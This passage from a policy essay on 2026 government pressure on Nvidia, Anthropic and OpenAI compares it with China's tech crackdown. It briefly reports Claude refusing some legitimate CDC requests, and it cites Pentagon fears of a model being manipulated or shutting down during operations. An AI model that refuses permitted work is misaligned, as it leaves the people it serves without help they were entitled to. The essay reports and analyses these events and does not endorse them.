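Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia called it a resignation, but Barmann (2026) noted in *Jensen Huang Resigns, Nvidia Shares Tumble* that it came less than a day after reports that the board was considering removing him. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily, and the board began looking for a permanent successor.

AFP's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) put the company's loss in market value that week at about $800 billion. The first reaction was partly panic. Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported that the shares were down only about 4% by midday.

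Trump said on 16 November that he did not know whether Alice Huang was a spy and "would not mind" if Jensen Huang came back. The next day Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring him back, which is the best evidence that the directors had meant the departure to last. By 20 November Trump wanted Jensen Huang to apologise and return, and on 22 November he publicly urged the board to reinstate him.

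Nvidia's board met late that night, and Semafor reported that Trump joined by telephone to argue for Huang's return. *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" and that the directors had asked for an assurance about national security. "And we gave him assurance at least with everything we know," he said. The White House confirmed that he had been "totally involved".

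On 23 November Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The company said that input from senior levels of the government had made the directors confident that he posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or describe what they knew. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30%.

In this case, a private board imposed the penalty and the government got it reversed. By contrast, when Lockheed's leaders resigned over bribery in 1976, the Treasury Secretary welcomed the change.

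The effect of the president's call is harder to judge. He had no legal power to choose Nvidia's chief executive, and no report describes him making a threat. But Nvidia needs export licences from his administration, so its directors had a reason to listen even if he never mentioned the licences. Some directors had wanted Huang back all along, according to Semafor. Stanciuc also reports that a leading candidate, Rene Haas of the chip designer Arm, had signed a new contract with Arm. The board might have changed its mind without the call, though probably not within six days.

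### What is established and what is alleged

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Jensen Huang have a relationship with Alice Huang? | He has acknowledged it |
| Was she working for Chinese intelligence? | American officials suspect so; China denies it; Reuters could not verify it |
| Did she obtain secrets from him? | He denies it; the board had no reason to believe she obtained trade secrets, but its inquiry continues |
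| Do smugglers take Nvidia's chips into China? | Huang told senators that he believes they do |
| Did Megaspeed divert chips to China? | Criminal investigators are still examining this; Megaspeed says its business is lawful |
| Did Huang or Nvidia break the law? | The Justice Department says it has no evidence of wrongdoing |
| Did Trump press for the reinstatement? | He and the White House have confirmed it |

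The suspicion about Alice Huang is based mainly on claims by unnamed officials. Two sources told Reuters that she was probably someone who shared information rather than a trained spy, and that intelligence agencies were still trying to determine her relationship with China's Ministry of State Security. Singapore's police found too little evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed. The government also barred her from returning. The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reach her for comment.

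The assurance to the board was therefore weaker than it sounded. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the attorney general had told Trump the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That is relevant and fair to Huang, whom nobody has charged with anything. But a person can be a security risk without breaking the law, for example because a foreign government has learned how to approach him. The agencies that would know were still investigating when the officials gave their assurance.

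### Why the administration wanted him back

Trump said reinstating Huang would be the best thing for Nvidia and the country, and afterwards called him a "Great Patriot and National Treasure". Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, said, "We have to protect our geniuses." Few officials have expressed the idea of a national champion so plainly, though Trump and Cheung applied it to a man rather than a company.

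Officials also had an economic motive, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*, which describes a weekend of strategising inside the administration. This is the more persuasive explanation. Nvidia is among the world's most valuable companies, and a fall in its shares hurts pension funds and the AI companies that depend on investors' confidence. The motive is closer to the reason for saving a large bank than to an argument about China.

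Investors clearly valued Huang's return, perhaps for his skill or perhaps because they concluded that the president would now protect the company. The jump in the share price seems to support the administration, but a share price measures what shareholders expect to earn, not whether America would have had fewer or worse chips under someone else. Huang has led Nvidia for 33 years, so replacing him would have been a real risk, but engineers and factories don't stop working when a chief executive leaves. Eleven days were too few to show whether the supply or quality of chips would have suffered.

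Trump did say, however, that Nvidia should continue investigating its own compliance with export controls. The board kept its inquiry open and created a committee on national security and exports.

### The reaction in Congress

The first Republicans to complain mostly had little to lose. Mascaro and Jalonick (2026) reported in *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* that senior Republicans were largely quiet, while several who were leaving Congress spoke forcefully. Senator John Cornyn, who had lost his primary after Trump endorsed his opponent, asked what the basis was for claiming there was no security risk and whether the FBI had ever warned Huang about such approaches.

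Democratic senators suspected corruption. Ron Wyden said the reinstatement showed that national security was "for sale", and Ruben Gallego wanted to know who had traded Nvidia shares before the announcement. Neither offered evidence that anyone had paid for the decision. Critics had stronger grounds for complaint about the Commerce Department, which enforces the export controls and whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has close ties to Nvidia. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said earlier in November that Commerce's delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed frustrated him.

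Republican committee leaders had acted before the reinstatement. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had asked Huang and Lutnick to testify by 13 November, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared before Scott's committee two days later.

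Both sides at that hearing relied on the race argument. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that America "must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI should run on American technology. Scott also said that America must not lose the race, but used this to argue for discipline. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, he said it made no difference to him how rich an executive was or how "indispensable" people thought him. He was asking whether the government could trust such companies without permanent oversight. Elizabeth Warren, who takes over the committee in January, said the main question was why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security.

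Huang apologised for his conduct and denied ever giving Alice Huang confidential information. He also partly answered Cornyn's question, writing that the government had never briefed him about her. If he is right, officials investigating Megaspeed, who perhaps suspected its chief executive, did not warn the head of the company that supplied it. They may have wanted to protect the investigation.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia often can't tell who ends up using its chips, because other companies build them into computers that they then sell or rent out. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes his proposed remedy, a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps verify where chips are. He conceded that some customers and countries might refuse it. Under this arrangement, the government would rely on Nvidia's software, and on the willingness of Nvidia's customers to use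 it, to enforce its own export controls.

At the hearing, Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, called for subpoenas of board members. The committee authorised one for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

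Democratic leaders plan to investigate Huang's reinstatement once they control Congress in January, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill* (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026). They can then compel testimony and embarrass the people involved, but they can't dismiss Huang, and Trump could veto any law aimed at Nvidia.

### Dependence on a company and on its leader

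The United States depended on its chip industry as much in 1996 as it had in 1987, but it could still end Sematech's subsidy because the consortium's members could pay for the research themselves and wanted to. Sematech is therefore a good model for limiting support. It is a poor test of whether a government can discipline a national champion, because no official had to overcome a champion's resistance.

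Washington wanted Intel's factories and had no particular attachment to Tan, so threatening his job carried little risk. Trump dropped his demand that Tan resign after about four days, but persisted longer in demanding shares in the company.

South Korea relied heavily on Samsung, yet its courts twice sent Lee to prison, and the company kept making chips. Two presidents from rival parties were willing to soften or undo the sentences. At Nvidia, the directors let their chief executive go, and a president with the support of his own officials wanted him back. Both governments treated their need for a company as a need for the person who ran it, without showing that the company depended on that person.

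Trump's treatment of Tan and Huang comes close to testing whether a government spares a company because it depends on it or because it lacks the will to act. Both men faced questions about China, and Trump attacked Tan, whose company mattered less to the AI industry. Dependence could explain the difference, but personal access explains it at least as well. Trump had a much warmer relationship with Huang in 2026 than with Tan in 2025, and a single meeting was enough to change his mind about Tan. The accusations against the two men were also different.

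A pardon is at least a public act. Yoon had to sign Lee's and his ministry had to give a reason, so South Koreans could judge both the decision and the reason. Trump needed no formal power to help Huang, so the public knows about his call only because insiders told a reporter and Trump willingly confirmed it.

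## Government sanctions against AI companies in the United States and China

During 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, made it switch off its two most capable models, and got OpenAI to hold back a model. The government can therefore discipline individual frontier AI companies. It is less clear whether the government can hold them to general rules, because officials dealt with one company at a time and published no standard for the others.

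### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence or carry out offensive cyber operations. But their terms always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, which existed only in the contract.

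The Pentagon accepted this at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what was possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth thought that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations, and in January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

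Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that his other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

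The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

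Ending the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the contract's full value, so most of the pressure came from the threat to its other customers. More than a hundred of them contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures.

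### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her later that month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond. Congress had written the law at issue to stop an "adversary" from sabotaging military systems. By August the government was relying on a loss of trust in Anthropic. It had stopped arguing that the company could access models already running on those systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

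Lin also thought it inconsistent to threaten to commandeer Claude and then call its maker a likely saboteur. A government can badly need a product from a company it distrusts, so the two threats are easier to reconcile than she suggests, though Michael's friendly email is harder to explain.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington instead sided with the Pentagon, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and worried about overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen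 LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The Pentagon's worry has some basis. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic fixed the problem and nobody suggested malice, but the model's built-in limits had interfered with an agency's work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but a poor reason to stop a company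 that sells the Pentagon boots from using Claude in its accounts department.

The government's lawyers dropped that part of Hegseth's announcement, telling Lin that contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary on the law firm Wiley's website. Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin blocked the wider boycott and the government-wide ban.

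On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably rehear it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

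### Officials who kept using Anthropic's models

Civilian agencies obeyed the president quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and briefed officials on the model's hacking abilities. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April, and around the same time reporters learned that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, other parts of which were removing Anthropic's older models.

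Officials still disagreed about Anthropic in September, when *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on the company. The Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). By September it had nearly finished replacing Claude for classified work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

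### Release controls in the summer of 2026

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, the White House was working out how to review new models before release. It withdrew a draft executive order in late May and issued a slightly different one on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary 30-day review in which officials can use classified benchmarks to test powerful models for national security risks.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. Export controls formally restrict only foreigners' access, but American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export, which may be why both models went offline for everyone.

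According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic understood that officials believed they had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Public reports suggested that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, had warned the officials. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such a broad restriction. The government published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right. There is a good reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would teach people how to use it.

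Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos return on a limited basis after work with Anthropic that had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Both models were back by 1 July. Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6, and the company released it in stages, starting with partners it had vetted.

David Sacks, who has left government, warned that restricting access to the best American models would endanger the country's strategy for winning the AI race. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argued that the laboratories improve quickly because they keep overtaking one another. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but complained of "a moving target". The 19 days that Anthropic lost were only about a tenth of the seven-month lead over China.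 Pincus's complaint is therefore stronger than Sacks's, since a company can plan around a delay if it knows when to expect one and how to end it.

*Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports a related argument from five Democratic senators, who warned in August that customers would switch to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that customers were switching mainly because Chinese models were cheap and easy to adapt, although unpredictable policy made the problem worse. His explanation fits the evidence better, since companies were already moving routine work to Chinese models to save money.

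### Whether this amounts to licensing

Officials announced on 3 August that they had finished the voluntary framework, but they did not publish it and were still refusing to release information about it in November. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

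The argument is that a request stops being voluntary once the person making it can impose something worse on anyone who refuses. Anthropic's models went offline ten days after the president signed the voluntary order, so when the White House asked OpenAI for a delay, the company could guess what might follow a refusal. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives had come to believe officials expected early access and constant consultation around major launches. They may also have cooperated because a developer that shows its model to the government can share the blame if something goes wrong, and may learn about a flaw before criminals do.

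The arrangement lacked many of the usual features of licensing. A drug company knows which trials it has to run, gets a written decision and can challenge a refusal. An AI developer in 2026 had no published test to pass, and when officials only made a request, there was no formal order to challenge in court. Companies had many of the burdens of a licence without its protections, and the public had no assurance that officials had examined every dangerous model.

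### Coercion and general rules

A government can have great power to coerce a company but little ability to hold it to general rules. Coercion means making a particular company do what officials want. A general rule applies to every company in the same position, and officials enforce it by showing that a company broke it. Both abilities can grow together, as when a tax agency enforces a published tax code with heavy penalties. But officials who rely on coercion may put less effort into writing rules, which would also limit their own power.

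The states have been more willing to use general rules. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. No court has decided the cases, and OpenAI may have good defences, particularly on whether ChatGPT caused a given death.

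| Measure | Standard the company could know beforehand | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | An adversary might sabotage a system | One court struck down one designation, and another upheld the second |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None for releasing models | Officials relented after 19 days |
| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | None | OpenAI complied |
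| States' suits against OpenAI | A seller must not mislead customers about safety | Courts have not decided |

State attorneys general don't depend on OpenAI for military or intelligence work, and most of them answer to their own voters. That makes them freer to sue, though it also gives them a reason to pick targets that will please voters. Two of them had already used ordinary charity law to change OpenAI's structure without a trial. In 2025 the company wanted to free its business from its founding nonprofit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and accepted safety conditions before they let the reorganisation go ahead that October. This may be the deepest change any American authority has imposed on how a frontier AI company runs itself.

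State safety laws also bind every large developer, but their penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, about a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in March 2026. The law is more likely to work through publicity and whistleblowers, or because a company that lied in a required report would create evidence for later lawsuits against it. Federal attempts to override these laws have so far left them in place.

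### When a company can negotiate its way out

The summer's release controls changed what companies did, possibly for the better. Anthropic added safeguards, and fewer people had early access to GPT-5.6. The companies were accountable in the narrow sense that officials could make them respond. But accountability usually also means that a company has to answer for its conduct against a standard that outsiders know. Officials and companies settled these cases in private, so the public can't tell whether the government demanded enough or gave way too early.

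Private settlement makes access to officials more valuable. A company that breaks a published rule mainly needs good lawyers and engineers, but one facing a sanction that officials can impose overnight and lift after a conversation needs someone who can reach the commerce secretary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework and sent edits in late July. A White House official said that many other companies had taken part, but a small developer without a Washington office would struggle to have the same effect. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's offer of shares affected the decision on GPT-5.6.

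Favouritism alone does not explain how officials treated OpenAI and Anthropic. They restrained OpenAI too, although it had much better relations with the president than Anthropic did. Anthropic got its models back in less than three weeks, even though the president had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order, and the difference may reflect the companies' standing or a more serious flaw in Fable. Officials have not published their reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which, and other companies may assume that standing decided it.

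Other American contractors took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. Their trade associations told Lin that members feared the same treatment without any findings or hearing. Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the department. A government that can frighten its suppliers gets their cooperation, but they may tell it less about what their products can't safely do.

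Congress could instead give officials emergency power to stop a release at once, with the order lapsing within a few weeks unless they justified it to a judge. The hearing could be closed if the evidence was secret. Federal judges on a special court already review secret applications for intelligence surveillance. Such a law would keep the speed and confidentiality that officials need and make it harder to bargain over the result.

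### China's campaign against its technology companies

China's government has coerced its technology champions far more severely than the US government has coerced its own. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech and compared the country's banks to pawnshops. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was about to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators halted it on 3 November, two days before trading was due to start. They had reason to be concerned about Ant, which arranged huge numbers of consumer loans and left nearly all the risk with banks, but the timing persuaded many people that regulators were also punishing Ma.

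In April 2021 China's competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for preventing merchants from selling on rival sites. The fine was 4% of Alibaba's domestic sales in 2019. Didi, the country's main ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York that June despite the concerns of China's internet regulator about its data. Within days the regulator opened an investigation and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Existing customers could still book rides, so even then most of the service kept running. Didi gave up its New York listing in 2022 and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion that July. New customers could not sign up again until January 2023.

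Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, far more than they paid in fines. Alibaba alone lost over $500 billion between late 2020 and its low point in 2022. Technology companies cut jobs, and investors became reluctant to back start-ups. The campaign was one of several causes, along with severe pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and new competition for Alibaba. Officials began promising more predictable regulation in March 2022. In July 2023 they fined Ant and its subsidiaries about $1 billion and said they had mostly finished correcting the big platforms. Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025, along with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek.

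Angela Zhang, a law professor, explains this reversal in *High Wire* (2024). She argues that Chinese regulation swings between neglect and excess because of how information and orders travel through the hierarchy.

1. While the leadership wants growth, regulators leave successful companies alone, since an agency that hurts one could get into trouble.
2. Problems build up until the leadership signals that it is displeased.
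3. Agencies then compete to show their loyalty and to expand their own powers. Each acts without counting what the others are doing, so the combined effect is harsher than anyone planned.
4. Bad news reaches the top slowly. Once the damage to the economy is plain, the leadership signals again and the agencies retreat.

Another explanation is that Beijing found it depended on the companies for jobs and for technology that the United States was trying to deny it. The two explanations are compatible, because in Zhang's account leaders retreat when they realise how much damage the campaign is doing. Her account better explains why the campaign went so far, because a well-informed leadership guided only by its dependence on the companies would have stopped earlier.

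Chinese companies had little protection in the meantime. Alibaba publicly accepted its fine and did not contest it. Anthropic took the Pentagon to two courts and won in one. In November 2026, with the other case still open, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest share sale on record. Ant had lost its chance to set that record. The US sanctions had hurt Anthropic, but officials could not or did not stop investors from backing it.

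Since August 2023, a published rule in China has required chatbot developers to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the public. The assessment also enforces censorship, so developers must answer to the Communist Party at least as much as to their users. Zhang has argued that regulators are otherwise lenient with AI companies because the leadership again wants growth, which would put AI at the first step of her cycle. The Cairo Review calls the wider system "state steering". Officials can influence developers through data rules, purchasing, computing power and informal guidance, so they have little need to seize a company. Seizing one might also drive away the researchers who make it valuable.

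The Chinese government has recently become more interested in controlling AI exports. In August Bresnick described talk of denying foreigners access to the most advanced Chinese models. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with exemptions for technology that developers had already published. Such a rule could give Chinese companies the same problem that Anthropic had in June, although in this case the ministry published a draft.

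### How easily one AI company can replace another

Replacing Claude in classified work took the Pentagon about seven months, from the end of February to around October. Hegseth had originally allowed six. Under the invented numbers in the simple model of a credible threat, officials could tolerate stopping even a sole supplier if replacing it took only seven months. What the Pentagon lost in the switch is unknown, and nobody has published a comparison of how well the new models perform. But for most tasks, a frontier AI company in 2026 was much easier to replace than Boeing or SpaceX.

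Businesses also switched. One of Anthropic's partners, which paid it millions of dollars a year, moved to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Most users give a model instructions in ordinary language, so they can try the same instructions on another company's model, although they have to test the results again.

Mythos was an exception. The NSA wanted it in April despite the president's order, presumably because no other available model was as good at finding weaknesses in software. jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier laboratory, says armed forces can often use a slightly older, more reliable model, but in cyberwarfare a small advantage matters a lot. Such an advantage protects a company only until a competitor catches up. In June Axios cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had matched the best American ones on cybersecurity, but CAISI's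 later test of Kimi K3 suggested they had not.

Several developments could make the companies harder to replace.

- **Self-improvement.** If AI systems that speed up research let one company pull steadily ahead, its competitors' models would stop being adequate substitutes.
- **Secret work.** Anthropic's vetting took 18 months, so only companies that already have clearance can step in quickly. The Pentagon has begun using models tuned for military work, and each adaptation would add to the cost of leaving.
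- **Agents.** An organisation that has built thousands of automated tasks around one company's agents would have to rebuild and retest them.
- **Fewer companies.** Mergers or bankruptcies could leave the government with one or two suppliers. Several developers also rely on the same chips and cloud providers, so a failure there could affect them together.

The government can slow most of these by keeping contracts with several companies and insisting that it can move its data and software between them. That would protect it if one company refused or failed, but not if the companies all took the same position. Hegseth could dismiss Anthropic's two limits because his other suppliers accepted his terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If their employers had also insisted on the limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept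 the limits, use a weaker model or try to compel the companies by law.

Forcing an AI company to follow government orders might drive away the researchers who make it valuable. jhallard argues that a steel mill keeps producing under new orders, but a laboratory depends on a small number of researchers who are often rich, hold strong views about the work and can join a competitor the next day. A government that forced a company to retrain its model could end up controlling a company that had fallen behind. Meta's experience gives this argument some support, since it hired leading researchers at enormous salaries and still did not regain a leading position, which suggests that a good team is hard to reassemble once it breaks up. No government has yet tried to take over a frontier laboratory, and researchers who threaten to leave may not follow through. The argument also applies mainly to orders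 about how to do research, because a fine, a safety test or a duty to publish reports leaves the team intact.
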